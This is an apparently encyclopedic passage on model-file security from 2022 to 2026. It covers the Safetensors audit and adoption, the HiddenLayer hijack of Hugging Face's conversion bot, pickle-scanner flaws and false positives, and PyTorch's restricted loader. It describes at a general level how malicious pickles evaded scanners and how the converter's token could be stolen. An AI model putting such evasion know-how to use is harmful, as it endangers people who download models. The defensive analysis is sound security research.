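The first problem allowed an attacker to make a file that was valid in two formats. For example, someone could append a second model, in the Keras library's format, to a Safetensors file. A scanner might examine one model while the user's software loaded the other. The auditors demonstrated the general technique with their own report, a PDF that also opened as a ZIP archive with four sample files.

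An attacker could do something similar with the header. Hugging Face's loader would reject a header that listed the same array name twice, but many JSON readers silently keep either the first entry or the last. Two programs could therefore load different weights from the same file. In response, Hugging Face prohibited duplicate names in the specification and cautioned that other programs might not enforce the rule.

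Only one of the auditors' findings, in the conversion script, would let a malicious model run code. The script called PyTorch's load function without the restricted mode, so converting a malicious pickle would run the code inside it. The auditors did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers, so they left the severity undetermined. Hugging Face did offer an online converter, which downloaded a pickle, converted it and proposed the new file to the publisher. The company told users that anything bad in the file would be its problem, not theirs, and that it was "equipped" to deal with it.

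EleutherAI announced that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That fairly describes the format and its loader, but not the conversion script. Dahlgren and colleagues rated the library's protection against memory errors as strong, but its arithmetic, handling of incoming data and documentation as weak. They counted nine of the ten problems as resolved, although three of the fixes were only documentation or a warning. They cautioned that a review of fixed length could not find every flaw.

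Hugging Face did not take all of the auditors' advice. The auditors recommended replacing JSON in the next version of the format, so that different programs would not interpret the same header differently. They also wanted each file to begin with a recognisable marker and carry a version number, and wanted this done before more people adopted the format. The specification published after the audit included neither the marker nor the version number, and Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) still describes a JSON header. Changing the layout would have made new files unreadable to existing software, and by 2023 a large community already had files and programs that depended on it.

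### Changing the default in transformers

The audit was the third of five steps that the announcement set out for the transformers library. Hugging Face's developers would:

1. create Safetensors;
2. verify that it worked and delivered the promised speed;
3. verify that it was safe;
4. install it with every copy of transformers;
5. make it the default format for saving models.

The first two steps were well under way in late 2022. In release notes from that time, reproduced by the security company Safety, the transformers developers said they were continuing "to explore" Safetensors. The library's automated tests had included the format since November, according to a maintainer in Hugging Face's *Making safetensors a core dependency*. Anyone who installed Safetensors separately got some protection automatically, because transformers would then load a Safetensors file instead of a pickle if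 a repository had both.

The fourth step came in June 2023 with transformers 4.30.0. The release notes, Hugging Face's *huggingface/transformers v4.30.0*, cite the audit and announce that Safetensors is now a core dependency, so installing transformers also installs Safetensors. New installations then loaded Safetensors files when available but still saved models as pickles. In the discussion before the change, one maintainer called this "a good first step".

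Hugging Face then waited before changing how transformers saved models, because users with an old version of transformers and no Safetensors library could not open a model uploaded only as a Safetensors file. The developers planned to allow "a few months" for feedback and for enough users to install Safetensors that new models would work even on fairly old versions of transformers.

From version 4.35.0, released in November 2023, the Transformers library's usual save function stored PyTorch models as Safetensors files by default, according to release notes reproduced by the software-tracking service PyUp. Publishers who wanted the old format had to add `safe_serialization=False` each time they saved. The developers marked the change with a row of siren symbols and asked users to report unexpected warnings about missing weights and models that gave completely wrong or random results after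 reloading.

After transformers made Safetensors its default format for saving models, publishers who upgraded the library and changed nothing else began saving in the new format, perhaps without noticing. Transformers still loaded pickles, so unlike NumPy's change of default in 2019, this change did not stop anyone from opening old files.

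## 2022 to 2026: how far publishers moved to Safetensors

The new default in transformers affected only models saved from November 2023 onwards. Hundreds of thousands of models already on Hugging Face stayed in their old formats unless somebody converted them.

In 2025, researchers found pickle files in almost half of Hugging Face's popular repositories. Other researchers found them in fewer than one in ten in 2026, but they counted only new models. Both results are plausible because most publishers of new models had stopped using pickle, while publishers of older models seldom deleted their pickle files, even after adding a Safetensors copy.

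### Converting older models

Anyone could use Hugging Face's online converter on any public repository, even one they did not own. The publisher received the converted file as a pull request, a proposed change they could merge (accept), close or ignore. From March 2023, these pull requests came from an account called SFconvertbot.

Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, examined how far publishers of existing models moved to Safetensors. The researchers started with the 996,939 model repositories listed on Hugging Face in August 2024 and selected those created before Safetensors came out in September 2022 and last changed in 2024. They could open 1,032 of these. Publishers had made 4,889 changes to model files in those repositories. The researchers identified each file's format from its contents rather than its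 name, and found 418 changes that added Safetensors files.

In 95.7% of those 418 changes, the publisher merged a request from the converter. In the other 18 or so, someone added the file by other means. The earliest of these came six days after the format's release, from a contributor to Safetensors who belonged to the organisations that owned the repositories. Most of the others came after the default changed in November 2023. Eighteen cases are too few to prove much, but the timing suggests that publishers of older models rarely adopted the format until a bot offered them a file or their own software produced one.

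The converter added a Safetensors file without removing the old one, and 98.7% of the converted repositories still had their PyTorch file. Keeping the PyTorch file helps people whose software is too old to read Safetensors. But Casey and colleagues advise publishers to delete it, because a downloader may load the pickle by accident. A publisher who retrains a model may also update only one file, so that two people who download the same model get different results.

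Across the whole hub, the researchers collected 43,596 requests from the converter. Publishers had merged 13.9% of them, and 83.5% were still open. The merged share rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Of the requests made by Hugging Face's own staff, 93% were merged.

Casey and colleagues take the open requests as a sign that most developers either did not trust the converter or did not want to use it. But publishers may have left requests open because Hugging Face told them they could. It ended the text attached to each request with "Feel free to ignore this PR", and explained that the demonstration on the model's page would use the converted file whether or not the publisher merged it. Many requests also came from strangers, and some publishers had probably stopped maintaining their models.

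There is little direct evidence of distrust. The researchers found only 27 requests with at least two comments. The main concern in those comments was whether the converted model still behaved like the original. Some people reported files that would not load or that crashed the program. One found that the converted file produced the ordinary model's output instead of the refined version's. When someone asked what the format was for, another participant answered that it was more for faster loading in the Stable Diffusion web UI than for precaution.

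Some of these faults may have come from arrays that a model uses in two places under two names, which need extra handling in Safetensors. The converter drops one name and records the one it kept. It then reloads the new file and checks that every remaining array matches the original. A file can pass that check and still fail if the loading program does not reconnect the dropped name.

The sample of 1,032 repositories leaves out those created after Safetensors appeared, so it provides no evidence about new models. PyTorch's own format remained the most common one in the sample in every year up to 2024, as one would expect of old repositories.

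The sample also probably overstates how many publishers of old models converted them. Merging a conversion request changes a repository, so an otherwise abandoned repository could enter the sample if its publisher merged a request in 2024, but not if the publisher ignored it. The researchers' figures imply that about 399 of the 1,032 repositories, or 39%, had accepted a conversion, far above the 13.9% of all requests that publishers merged.

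### Hijacking the converter

The 2023 audit had warned that an attacker could run code by giving the conversion script a malicious pickle. Trail of Bits recommended using PyTorch's restricted loading mode if possible, and otherwise removing the script. Hugging Face at first only warned people who ran the script on their own computers.

In February 2024, eleven months after the auditors' review, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that the attack worked on the live service. The researchers added code to a copy of AlexNet, an image recognition model, and tried it on their own installation of the converter. The code ran, but the converter then stopped with an error because the sizes of the old and new files differed by more than 1%. Since the code ran as soon as the model loaded, before the size check, the researchers had it replace the check with a harmless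 function. Hugging Face's own converter then accepted the model and opened a pull request.

The service needed a token, which works like a password, to open requests as SFconvertbot. The researchers saw from the converter's code where it kept the token. To test whether an attacker could have sent the token elsewhere, they made their model send a message to a web address they controlled, and the message arrived. They did not take the token, but anyone who did could have proposed changes to any repository on the hub in the name of an official Hugging Face bot.

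An attacker might also have tampered with other people's conversions. The researchers built an imitation of the service and found that changes made by one visitor's code persisted after a page refresh. On the real service, an attacker could have replaced the function that saves converted files, so that later users received altered models. The attacker could also have stolen tokens from users who converted private repositories.

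The Safetensors format would not have prevented this, because it does not protect the weights. An attacker could have substituted, for example, a face recognition model trained to let a particular person through, and a publisher who looked at the proposed file would have seen only numbers.

Publishers had good reason to trust the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions by then. Google and Microsoft had both accepted some, including one for a Google image model with 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model, but questioned whether someone might already have compromised the service and urged publishers to check their repositories.

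The company told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing. By March 2026 the converter's code loaded PyTorch files in restricted mode, as the auditors had recommended. The fix may have come much sooner, because Casey and colleagues noticed a burst of 131 conversions on 27 March 2024 and guessed that a corrected converter had prompted it. They found no firm evidence for this, and a single organisation converting many models at once would have produced the same pattern.

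### Measuring formats across the hub

Two studies counted pickle files in popular repositories, which both defined as those with roughly a thousand or more downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues took ten measurements over about two years, using existing datasets for 2023 and their own for later dates. The *DITTO* study, which introduced a new scanner for pickle files, covered only repositories less than a year old.

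| | Repositories of any age, March 2025 | Repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study | PickleBall census | DITTO survey |
| Repositories examined | 16,661 | 10,023 |
| How the researchers identified pickle | File extension | Hugging Face's scan results, or loading or inspecting the file |
| Repositories containing pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% |
| Repositories with pickle only | 21% | Not given |

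The 2025 figure of 44.9% and the 2026 figure of 9.3% cover different groups of repositories, so they don't measure a one-year fall in pickle use. The 2025 figure includes models from before Safetensors existed, many of which people still download, while the 2026 figure covers new repositories. Older repositories are very unlikely to contain less pickle than new ones, so the 2026 share for popular repositories of all ages should be above 9.3%.

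The method of identifying files probably explains little of the gap, and the age of the models matters much more. Kellas and colleagues counted every file ending in .bin as a pickle, though they acknowledged that an extension only suggests what a file contains. In the later survey, only 580 of the 10,125 files with extensions that pickles often use turned out to be something else.

A repository that contains pickle may also offer its weights in a safe format. In March 2025, about 24% of popular repositories contained pickle alongside some other format. Some publishers had converted their weights and kept the old file. Others deliberately kept a backup, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Kellas and colleagues also found people who had adapted Llama 4, Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1, all originally released as Safetensors files, and included a small pickle that recorded their training settings. These repositories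 count as containing pickle, even though someone who loads only the weights never opens the pickle file.

The share of repositories with only pickle files is therefore a better measure of how many publishers had not switched, although it is also uncertain. Kellas and colleagues report 21%, but for another test they drew on 4,553 pickle-only repositories from the same survey, which would be 27% of the repositories in the final measurement. They do not explain the difference.

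Some well-known companies still used pickle. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only as pickles, as did more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Among the newer repositories, *DITTO* lists pickle models from OpenAI, IBM and NVIDIA with between 1.5 and 7.2 million monthly downloads each. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a large company can easily afford to convert a file.

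Kellas and colleagues point instead to developers' familiarity with PyTorch and to problems converting models. Libraries also differ in their default formats, which the researchers expect to coexist. Libraries for tasks like detecting objects in images or labelling names in text often save their own objects with the weights, which pickle can store but Safetensors cannot. The new default in transformers did not change what those libraries save.

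Safetensors may not have gained all of the share that pickle lost, because many people who run language models on their own computers use GGUF, a format from August 2023 that keeps a model's weights and settings in a single file. Like Safetensors, GGUF is designed to hold data rather than code. Still, the shift to Safetensors is clear for large language models. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes it as the default format for many leading models, and vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, reads it directly.

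Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, recorded whether each of 66,909 models used Safetensors, based on data they collected in February 2026. They did not report the overall share, but they compared the most downloaded 10% of the models with the least downloaded 80%. Safetensors was slightly more common in the top group. The difference was 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.1 counts as negligible. When they ranked models by likes instead, the difference was negligible. Publishers apparently had little popularity to gain by switching to Safetensors.

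Some published figures are far lower. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites another study's finding that only 6.6% of models had adopted Safetensors. This second-hand figure is hard to interpret without knowing which models the original study counted. Wu and colleagues started with about 2.67 million repositories and excluded those less than six months old. They then discarded the half of the remainder that were smaller than 300 megabytes, because small repositories often contained no model. Only 7% of the larger ones had at least two likes. A percentage of all repositories on the hub therefore mainly reflects empty repositories and models that hardly anyone uses.

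### What the download figures count

Kellas and colleagues report that repositories with pickle models had more than 2.1 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. Applegate and Kellas put the figure at 500 million two years earlier. The number of pickle files that people actually loaded each month was probably much smaller than the number of downloads.

Repositories that offered both pickle and Safetensors accounted for 1.7 billion of those 2.1 billion downloads. When someone loads one of these models with a recent version of transformers, the library fetches a small settings file called `config.json` and then the Safetensors weights instead of the pickle. Hugging Face counts this as a download of the repository, so it is included in the 2.1 billion even though the pickle wasn't downloaded.

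Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub by default measures downloads by counting requests for `config.json` or a few similar files, rather than for the weights. One model may have dozens of weight files, and counting each would inflate the total. For some libraries the hub counts a different file, which may be the pickle itself. It also counts requests for information about a file, so a program that only checks whether its saved copy is up to date can register as a download.

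The repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million monthly downloads. This figure is a better guide to how often people faced the risk, because their software had no Safetensors file to choose instead. It still overestimates how many pickles were loaded, since it includes requests that never fetched the weights.

Downloads of repositories with pickle grew along with the hub, where the number of repositories that qualified for the census rose from 2,296 to 16,661 over the same period. The growth in downloads therefore does not show that publishers were returning to pickle either.

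Leftover pickle files are still a risk to people who use old software or scripts that load the .bin file by name. An intruder who gained access to a repository with both formats could replace the pickle file and leave the Safetensors version untouched, so most users would notice nothing wrong.

### The move to the PyTorch Foundation

On 8 April 2026, Hugging Face handed Safetensors over to the PyTorch Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts PyTorch. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository and is responsible for governance. Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the daily work and sit on the project's steering committee, but people from other companies can become maintainers through a published process. Existing files and programs work as before.

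When Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, Hugging Face described it as the default format for distributing models on its own hub and others. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model* (2026), Matt White, the PyTorch Foundation's chief technology officer, called it "a de facto standard for open-weight model distribution". Both organisations had an interest in promoting the project, and neither gave a percentage. Their description is consistent with the low share of pickle among popular new models. It overstates adoption among older models, since many popular repositories still had only a pickle in 2025.

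Most of the maintainers' plans concern speed and efficiency, which had already attracted many users to the format. They want to load weights directly onto graphics cards and other accelerators, let each machine in a group read only its own part of a model, and support more of the number types that make models smaller.

Hugging Face is working with PyTorch's developers so that Safetensors "may be used within PyTorch core" for saving and loading models, which could further reduce the use of pickle. The company gave no date. If PyTorch's save function wrote Safetensors files by default, the change would reach publishers who use PyTorch directly or through smaller libraries, many of whom the transformers default did not reach. PyTorch would still need another format for the objects that Safetensors cannot store.

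## 2022 to 2026: scanning uploaded models for malicious code

Safetensors did not remove the pickle files already on Hugging Face. According to the security company ReversingLabs, Hugging Face saw three options: ban pickle files, do nothing, or make them as safe as possible. It chose the third, and since 2022 it has scanned uploaded files and shown the results on the model's page.

By October 2025, scanners from several companies covered more than two million public repositories, with no work required from publishers. The scanners caught crude attacks, but most of their warnings were about harmless files, and researchers kept finding malicious files the scanners had missed.

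### From upload to label

Hugging Face scans files each time someone changes a repository. An early help page, written while Safetensors was still an experiment, describes two checks. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, looks for ordinary malware. Hugging Face acknowledged that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, so it added a separate pickle scan.

The pickle scan lists a file's imports without loading the file and checks each one against lists of safe and unsafe names. Hugging Face does this with Picklescan, an open-source tool that anyone can run. Its PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows an example scan of a repository called "totally-harmless-model". The scan reports one infected file, a pickle that imports `eval`, which runs Python code supplied as text.

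Visitors to a repository see the list of imports beside each pickle, with suspicious ones highlighted. If any file looks unsafe, a message warns them about the whole repository. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or its scan may have failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.

The warning does not stop anyone from downloading the file. The software company JFrog pointed this out in early 2024 in its report *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. Hugging Face advises the repository's owner to delete the suspicious file, which does not help if the owner is the attacker. Its staff have removed or blocked malicious models after other people reported them. Many users never see the warning because they download models through a program instead of visiting the page. The security company Protect AI examined the hub's scans and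 found that such programs gave no warning about flagged files.

### About 100 malicious models

JFrog ran its own scanner over new models on Hugging Face several times a day. By early 2024 it had found around 100 with payloads it considered harmful, not counting false alarms. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about 95% were PyTorch models, and about a fifth opened a reverse shell, which lets someone run commands remotely on the victim's computer.

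Most of the 100 models were probably not attacks. JFrog wrote that researchers and bug bounty hunters had made most of the payloads, though it gave no count. One payload, for example, only opened the calculator on a Mac.

A model from a new user called baller423 particularly worried JFrog. It opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network. After the model disappeared, JFrog found a near copy that connected to a different address and whose model card told people not to download it. JFrog suspected that researchers had made both models, but said researchers should not publish working attacks that connect to real machines. To learn more, JFrog let the attacker's server connect to a decoy computer stocked with fake secrets. The connection ended after a day, and no one had sent a command.

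Users had also reported another model from the publisher of the near copy, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog inferred from the reports that these users were victims. They may equally have spotted the payload without loading the model, so the reports are weak evidence that anyone was harmed.

In October 2024, Beatrice Casey, who later led the study of Safetensors conversions, and two co-authors reported a similar mixture in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. They loaded 12,973 model files in an isolated environment and recorded what each one did. Fourteen were malicious. Nine contained the same reverse shell code with different addresses, and it closely resembled the code JFrog had published. Three opened a web browser, and two ran trivial commands. Two of the browser files contained a comment that began "just to be extra sneaky", which suggested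 to the researchers that their creators were experimenting.

### Protect AI, JFrog and other partners

Before partnering with Hugging Face, Protect AI scanned more than 400,000 of the site's models with its own tool, ModelScan. It found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. ModelScan also checked formats other than pickle, including Keras, where some models have a "Lambda layer" that can hold Python code.

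In October 2024 Hugging Face began using Guardian, Protect AI's commercial scanner, on all public model repositories. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

JFrog's scanner followed on 4 March 2025. It extracts any code in a model, translates it into readable form and examines what it does before raising any alarm. In August Cisco announced an updated ClamAV engine to scan every public file on the hub. In October Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many antivirus programs. VirusTotal (2025) said the aim was to help users understand the risks before they download a file.

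*Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) explains that Hugging Face sends VirusTotal a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, rather than the file itself. VirusTotal returns a verdict if it has already analysed an identical file. This can identify a known malicious file wherever it reappears, but changing a single byte produces a new hash, so the changed file no longer matches the original.

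The companies also disagree about what deserves a warning. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because attackers can disguise harmful code as innocent. JFrog tries to show that the code would do harm. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page about the JFrog scanner, notes that code in model weights "is not always malicious". Protect AI's figure of 51,700 models and JFrog's figure of 100 therefore measure different things, and the larger figure is not a count of attacks.

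### Why most warnings are false

JFrog (2025) reported when it joined the hub that more than 96% of the models that pickle scanning had marked as unsafe were harmless. JFrog was promoting a rival scanner, but independent researchers put the figure at about 98% in 2026.

One common cause of false positives is `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but ordinary programs that detect objects in images use it too. A list of a file's imports shows that the file uses `getattr`, but not why. In another case, the hub's scanners flagged a harmless test file as unsafe, although the uploader had given it a name indicating that any detection would be a false positive.

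Scanners marked more than 28,000 models as suspicious, including a legitimate one with three million monthly downloads. JFrog blamed the practice of flagging every model that contains a Lambda layer and thought users had learned to ignore the label.

More careful analysis can remove many of these errors, but malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner gives mostly false warnings. A November 2026 scan of GGUF repositories found 5 malicious ones among 226,310. Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would give about 2,260 false warnings, and a user who saw a warning would have a chance of about 1 in 450 that it was genuine. The share of genuine warnings is

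malicious files caught ÷ (malicious files caught + harmless files × false-alarm rate).

With the same five malicious repositories, different false-alarm rates give these results:

| False-alarm rate | False warnings | Genuine share of all warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 2,260 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | About 226 | 2% |
| 0.01% | About 23 | 18% |
| 0.002% | About 5 | About half |

Casey's team ran into this problem in their 2024 study. Their tracer, which recorded what each model did, wrongly flagged only 72 of nearly 13,000 harmless files (0.6%), but those false alarms made up five out of six of its warnings. The 72 files had briefly opened a connection to the computer they were running on, probably to test its network software. The researchers could check all 86 flagged files by hand, but nobody could do that for the tens of thousands of flagged models on the hub.

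The high share of false warnings is also a good reason for Hugging Face to warn people rather than block files. By JFrog's figure, if it had blocked every model the pickle scan marked as unsafe, at least 24 out of 25 blocked models would have been harmless.

### Files that got past the scanners

In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two malicious models, each containing a reverse shell, that Hugging Face had not flagged. Their publishers had packed them in an unusual archive format, which is probably why picklescan missed them. PyTorch's standard load function could not open that format, so a victim would have had to unpack the models some other way. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reported that ReversingLabs researcher Karlo Zanki thought they looked more like a proof of concept than an active attack.

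The pickles inside were also damaged, and ReversingLabs found that this exposed a more general weakness in picklescan. The scanner checked whether a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, and stopped with an error if it wasn't. Python doesn't check first, so it could run malicious code before reaching the damage. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within a day and changed picklescan to detect threats in damaged files.

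JFrog found three more flaws in picklescan that year and described them in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). Each received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

| Entry in the CVE catalogue | Weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-10155 | Picklescan relied on a file's extension more than its contents | The scan could fail on a file that PyTorch would load |
| CVE-2025-10156 | Picklescan stopped when an archive failed an integrity check that PyTorch skips | The scan could fail on a file that PyTorch would load |
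| CVE-2025-10157 | Picklescan compared module names too literally | It rated some dangerous imports as merely suspicious |

JFrog told picklescan's maintainers about the flaws on 29 June 2025, and they released a fix on 2 September. MITRE published its public catalogue entry for the extension flaw, *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), on 17 September. JFrog published its full account in December and called the flaws "zero-day", a term for flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists. By then the fix had been out for three months, and only people still running older versions of picklescan were at risk.

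In both cases where the scan failed, as with the damaged pickles, picklescan and the loading software treated the same file differently. The auditors of Safetensors had warned in 2023 of a similar danger, that two programs might read the same file differently. Treating a failed scan as a warning is a partial remedy. JFrog advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails, but on Hugging Face a failed scan may leave the file with no badge.

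Picklescan's denylist of dangerous functions can still be incomplete after its file handling is fixed. In June 2026 the vulnerability tracker stack.watch listed another critical flaw in picklescan. The denylist in versions before 0.0.33 omitted two Python functions that an attacker could use to run code. Trail of Bits had uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository and confirmed that Hugging Face's scanners missed it. Trail of Bits argued that no denylist can work reliably, because its maintainers would have to think of every dangerous function in practically every Python library.

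Trail of Bits offered an alternative in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*. The company inspected 3,000 pickles from popular repositories, found that most used the same few imports, and put the harmless imports on an allowlist. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. Trail of Bits had made the malicious files by inserting payloads into ordinary models, so the test did not include attacks designed by others. A false-alarm rate of 1% would also mean 10,000 false warnings for every million harmless files.

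JFrog defends denylists, arguing that a strict allowlist slows developers down and tempts them to switch the protection off. It also argues that a dedicated research team can keep a denylist current, a service JFrog sells. Hugging Face's early help page had favoured an allowlist and proposed flagging any model file with an import not on it.

### A test with planted attacks

In 2024, Casey and colleagues also compared Hugging Face's flags with attacks of their own. The 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 repositories contained 22,834 model files. The researchers classed every format except Safetensors as unsafe, which covered 13,466 of the files. They added code to copies of the files and loaded them. If the attack worked, the code created a text file containing the word "HACKED".

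The attack succeeded on 10,096 (96%) of the 10,528 files in formats the researchers could alter. Most failures came from missing software. For some formats, including ONNX, which many companies use to move models between programs, the victim would also have had to run the hidden command by hand.

The researchers then looked up the original files on Hugging Face, whose scanner had flagged 5,137 of the 13,466 (38%). They concluded that they had exploited 8,329 models that the scanner had not flagged.

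That conclusion goes too far because the test does not show how many attacks Hugging Face's scan would have missed. Hugging Face had scanned the harmless originals, not the altered copies. The 8,329 also include 2,938 files in the NumPy and HDF5 formats, which the researchers did not attack. The result does show that the scan looked only for pickles at the time, so visitors could not infer that an unflagged ONNX or HDF5 file was safe.

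### Learning to recognise malicious files

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) replaced the denylist with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell malicious files from harmless ones. The classifier uses the proportion of each type of pickle instruction in a file and ignores the names of imported functions. The most successful version is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

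The researchers collected 727 pickle files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. They labelled each file by translating it into Python code and examining the code, without running the file. They also tested SafePickle on 82 malicious and 255 harmless files that Kellas and colleagues assembled for PickleBall, a restricted loader with a separate policy for each software library. The table shows the percentage of malicious files that each tool caught and the percentage of harmless files that it passed.

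| Tool | Malicious caught, own collection | Harmless passed, own collection | Malicious caught, PickleBall collection | Harmless passed, PickleBall collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePickle (random forest) | 87.5 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 60.8 |
| picklescan | 97.5 | 0 | 97.2 | 92.6 |
| ModelScan | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Fickling | 57.1 | 85.7 | 88.2 | 57.1 |
| ClamAV | 3.8 | 99.9 | 26.8 | 99.2 |
| VirusTotal, by hash | 7.7 | 99.8 | 7.7 | 92.8 |

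Ohayon and colleagues summarise the results with the F1 score, which is high only if a tool catches most malicious files and most of its warnings are right. On their own collection of files, SafePickle scored 90.01%, and the existing scanners scored between 7.23% and 62.75%.

SafePickle's published F1 score of 90.01% overstates its lead over picklescan. It matches the average of SafePickle's F1 score for malicious files and its much higher score for harmless files, while picklescan's published score counts malicious files only. SafePickle's percentages fit a test on 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, of which it classified 14 and 126 correctly. Those counts give an F1 score of 82% for malicious files, which is still higher than picklescan's.

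The collection also seems to have been unusually hard for picklescan, which wrongly flagged all 648 harmless files in it but only about 7% of the harmless files in the PickleBall collection. Many of the 648 may have been files that picklescan was already known to flag. On the PickleBall collection, picklescan scored 86.79% and SafePickle, trained only on its authors' files, scored 81.22%. SafePickle's score rose to 90.94% when the researchers trained it on PickleBall files, so it may need frequent retraining as models change.

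SafePickle did better with files designed to evade scanners. It detected all nine that the researchers rebuilt from an earlier study, most of which hid a pickle inside layers of compression that other scanners could not open. It also detected all five malicious files from real uploads, while picklescan detected four. SafePickle took less than a thousandth of a second per file, while picklescan took about a sixth of a second.

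However, it would still raise too many false alarms to replace the hub's scanners. Even on the study's own collection, it wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless files, or some 31,000 per million. Attackers could presumably also learn to imitate the instruction counts of ordinary models.

### Why scanning spread so quickly

Guardian scanned 1.41 million repositories in about six months, whereas publishers had not accepted most of the converter's Safetensors files. The main difference is that scanning does not need the publisher's agreement. *Hugging Face Teams Up with Protect AI*, the post announcing the partnership, told publishers "there's nothing you have to do". Adding a label to a model also does not break anyone's program, while changing a library's default can.

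Hugging Face had reason of its own to take malicious pickles seriously, because researchers from the security company Wiz had used pickle to run code inside its computing environment. Hugging Face says it has resolved the problem.

Security companies get publicity from scanning models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. Visitors see the scanners' names beside files, and DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* (2025) describes a "JFrog Certified" checkmark on models. JFrog and Protect AI also sell products that block dangerous models before they reach a customer's computers, and both mention these products in their posts about Hugging Face. Finding new flaws also attracts attention. The trade press covered three flaws that JFrog found in picklescan, for example in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*.

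VirusTotal also expects the partnership to expand its research into threats to AI models. Protect AI pays outside researchers for new ways to attack model files, and had received more than 200 reports by April 2025. It adds what it learns to Guardian, which scans models on the hub. Protect AI says Guardian flagged models affected by a serious Keras flaw to Hugging Face's users before the flaw became public.

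### False assurance and the cost of an attack

Critics of scanning worry that people will load a stranger's pickle because the scanner shows no warning. Van Rossum and Peters had removed pickle's own safety check for much the same reason. The 2025 survey about loading models suggests that scanners reassure people. Hugging Face warns that its check is not foolproof, but the warning is on a help page that few downloaders are likely to read.

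Defenders of scanning can reply that it makes attacks harder. Most of the malicious models researchers have found were simple, and many shared the same code. Picklescan caught about 97% of the malicious files in each of the two collections Ohayon and colleagues used. To evade it, an attacker needs a new method, which may stop working once it is reported. Developers can also improve scanners before an attacker finds the next gap. Cisco has released pickle-fuzzer, a free tool that generates awkward pickle files to show developers where their scanners fail.

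The 97% figure probably overstates the protection, because researchers are more likely to find malicious files that scanners can recognise. Attackers can also run picklescan on their own computers and upload a file only when it passes. The three flaws JFrog reported remained open for nine weeks afterwards, and an attacker who had found them independently could have used them for longer.

Scanning protects well against people who copy a published attack, but much less against someone willing to spend a few days looking for a gap in the scanner. A company already loading thousands of unfamiliar models clearly benefits from removing the crude attacks. For an individual deciding whether to trust one pickle from a stranger, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the file is safe. PyTorch's restricted loader protects that person better, because it does not depend on anyone having recognised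 the attack.

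## 2022 to 2026: PyTorch restricts what it loads by default

In October 2022 PyTorch's developers added an option called `weights_only`, which lets a pickle file call only functions on an allowlist. They made it the default in January 2025.

Kellas and colleagues tested the restricted mode on 84 malicious models, and it blocked all of them. It also rejected many harmless models, and the developers of some libraries turned it off to keep their models working. A security researcher later found two serious flaws in it, which still affect users of old PyTorch versions.

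### How the restricted mode works

When a program calls `torch.load` with `weights_only=True`, PyTorch uses its own version of Python's pickle machine. This version carries out the same instructions under stricter rules. Comments in PyTorch's source code describe most of these rules.

| Instruction | Python's pickle machine | PyTorch's restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports any module and fetches any function or class from it | Looks up the name in a fixed dictionary and stops if it is missing |
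| REDUCE | Calls any function | Calls only functions on the allowlist |
| BUILD, which fills in an object's contents | Works on any object | Works only on PyTorch's arrays and parameters and on ordered tables |
| APPEND, which adds an item | Works on any object that accepts items | Works only on lists |

When someone loads a state dict that contains one array, the file includes the names of `OrderedDict`, Python's type for an ordered table, and one of PyTorch's own functions for rebuilding arrays. PyTorch finds both in its dictionary of allowed names. The REDUCE instruction calls the function with the array's shape and the position of its numbers, and the SETITEM instruction then puts the finished array into the table under its name.

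If the file names `os.system` instead, PyTorch stops with an error and never imports the `os` module. Trail of Bits had noticed that GLOBAL is dangerous because importing a module runs its code, and the restriction removes that danger too.

PyTorch's first allowlist, in 2022, included only numbers, text, lists, tables and the library's own types for arrays and their storage. Users could later add functions and classes they trusted.

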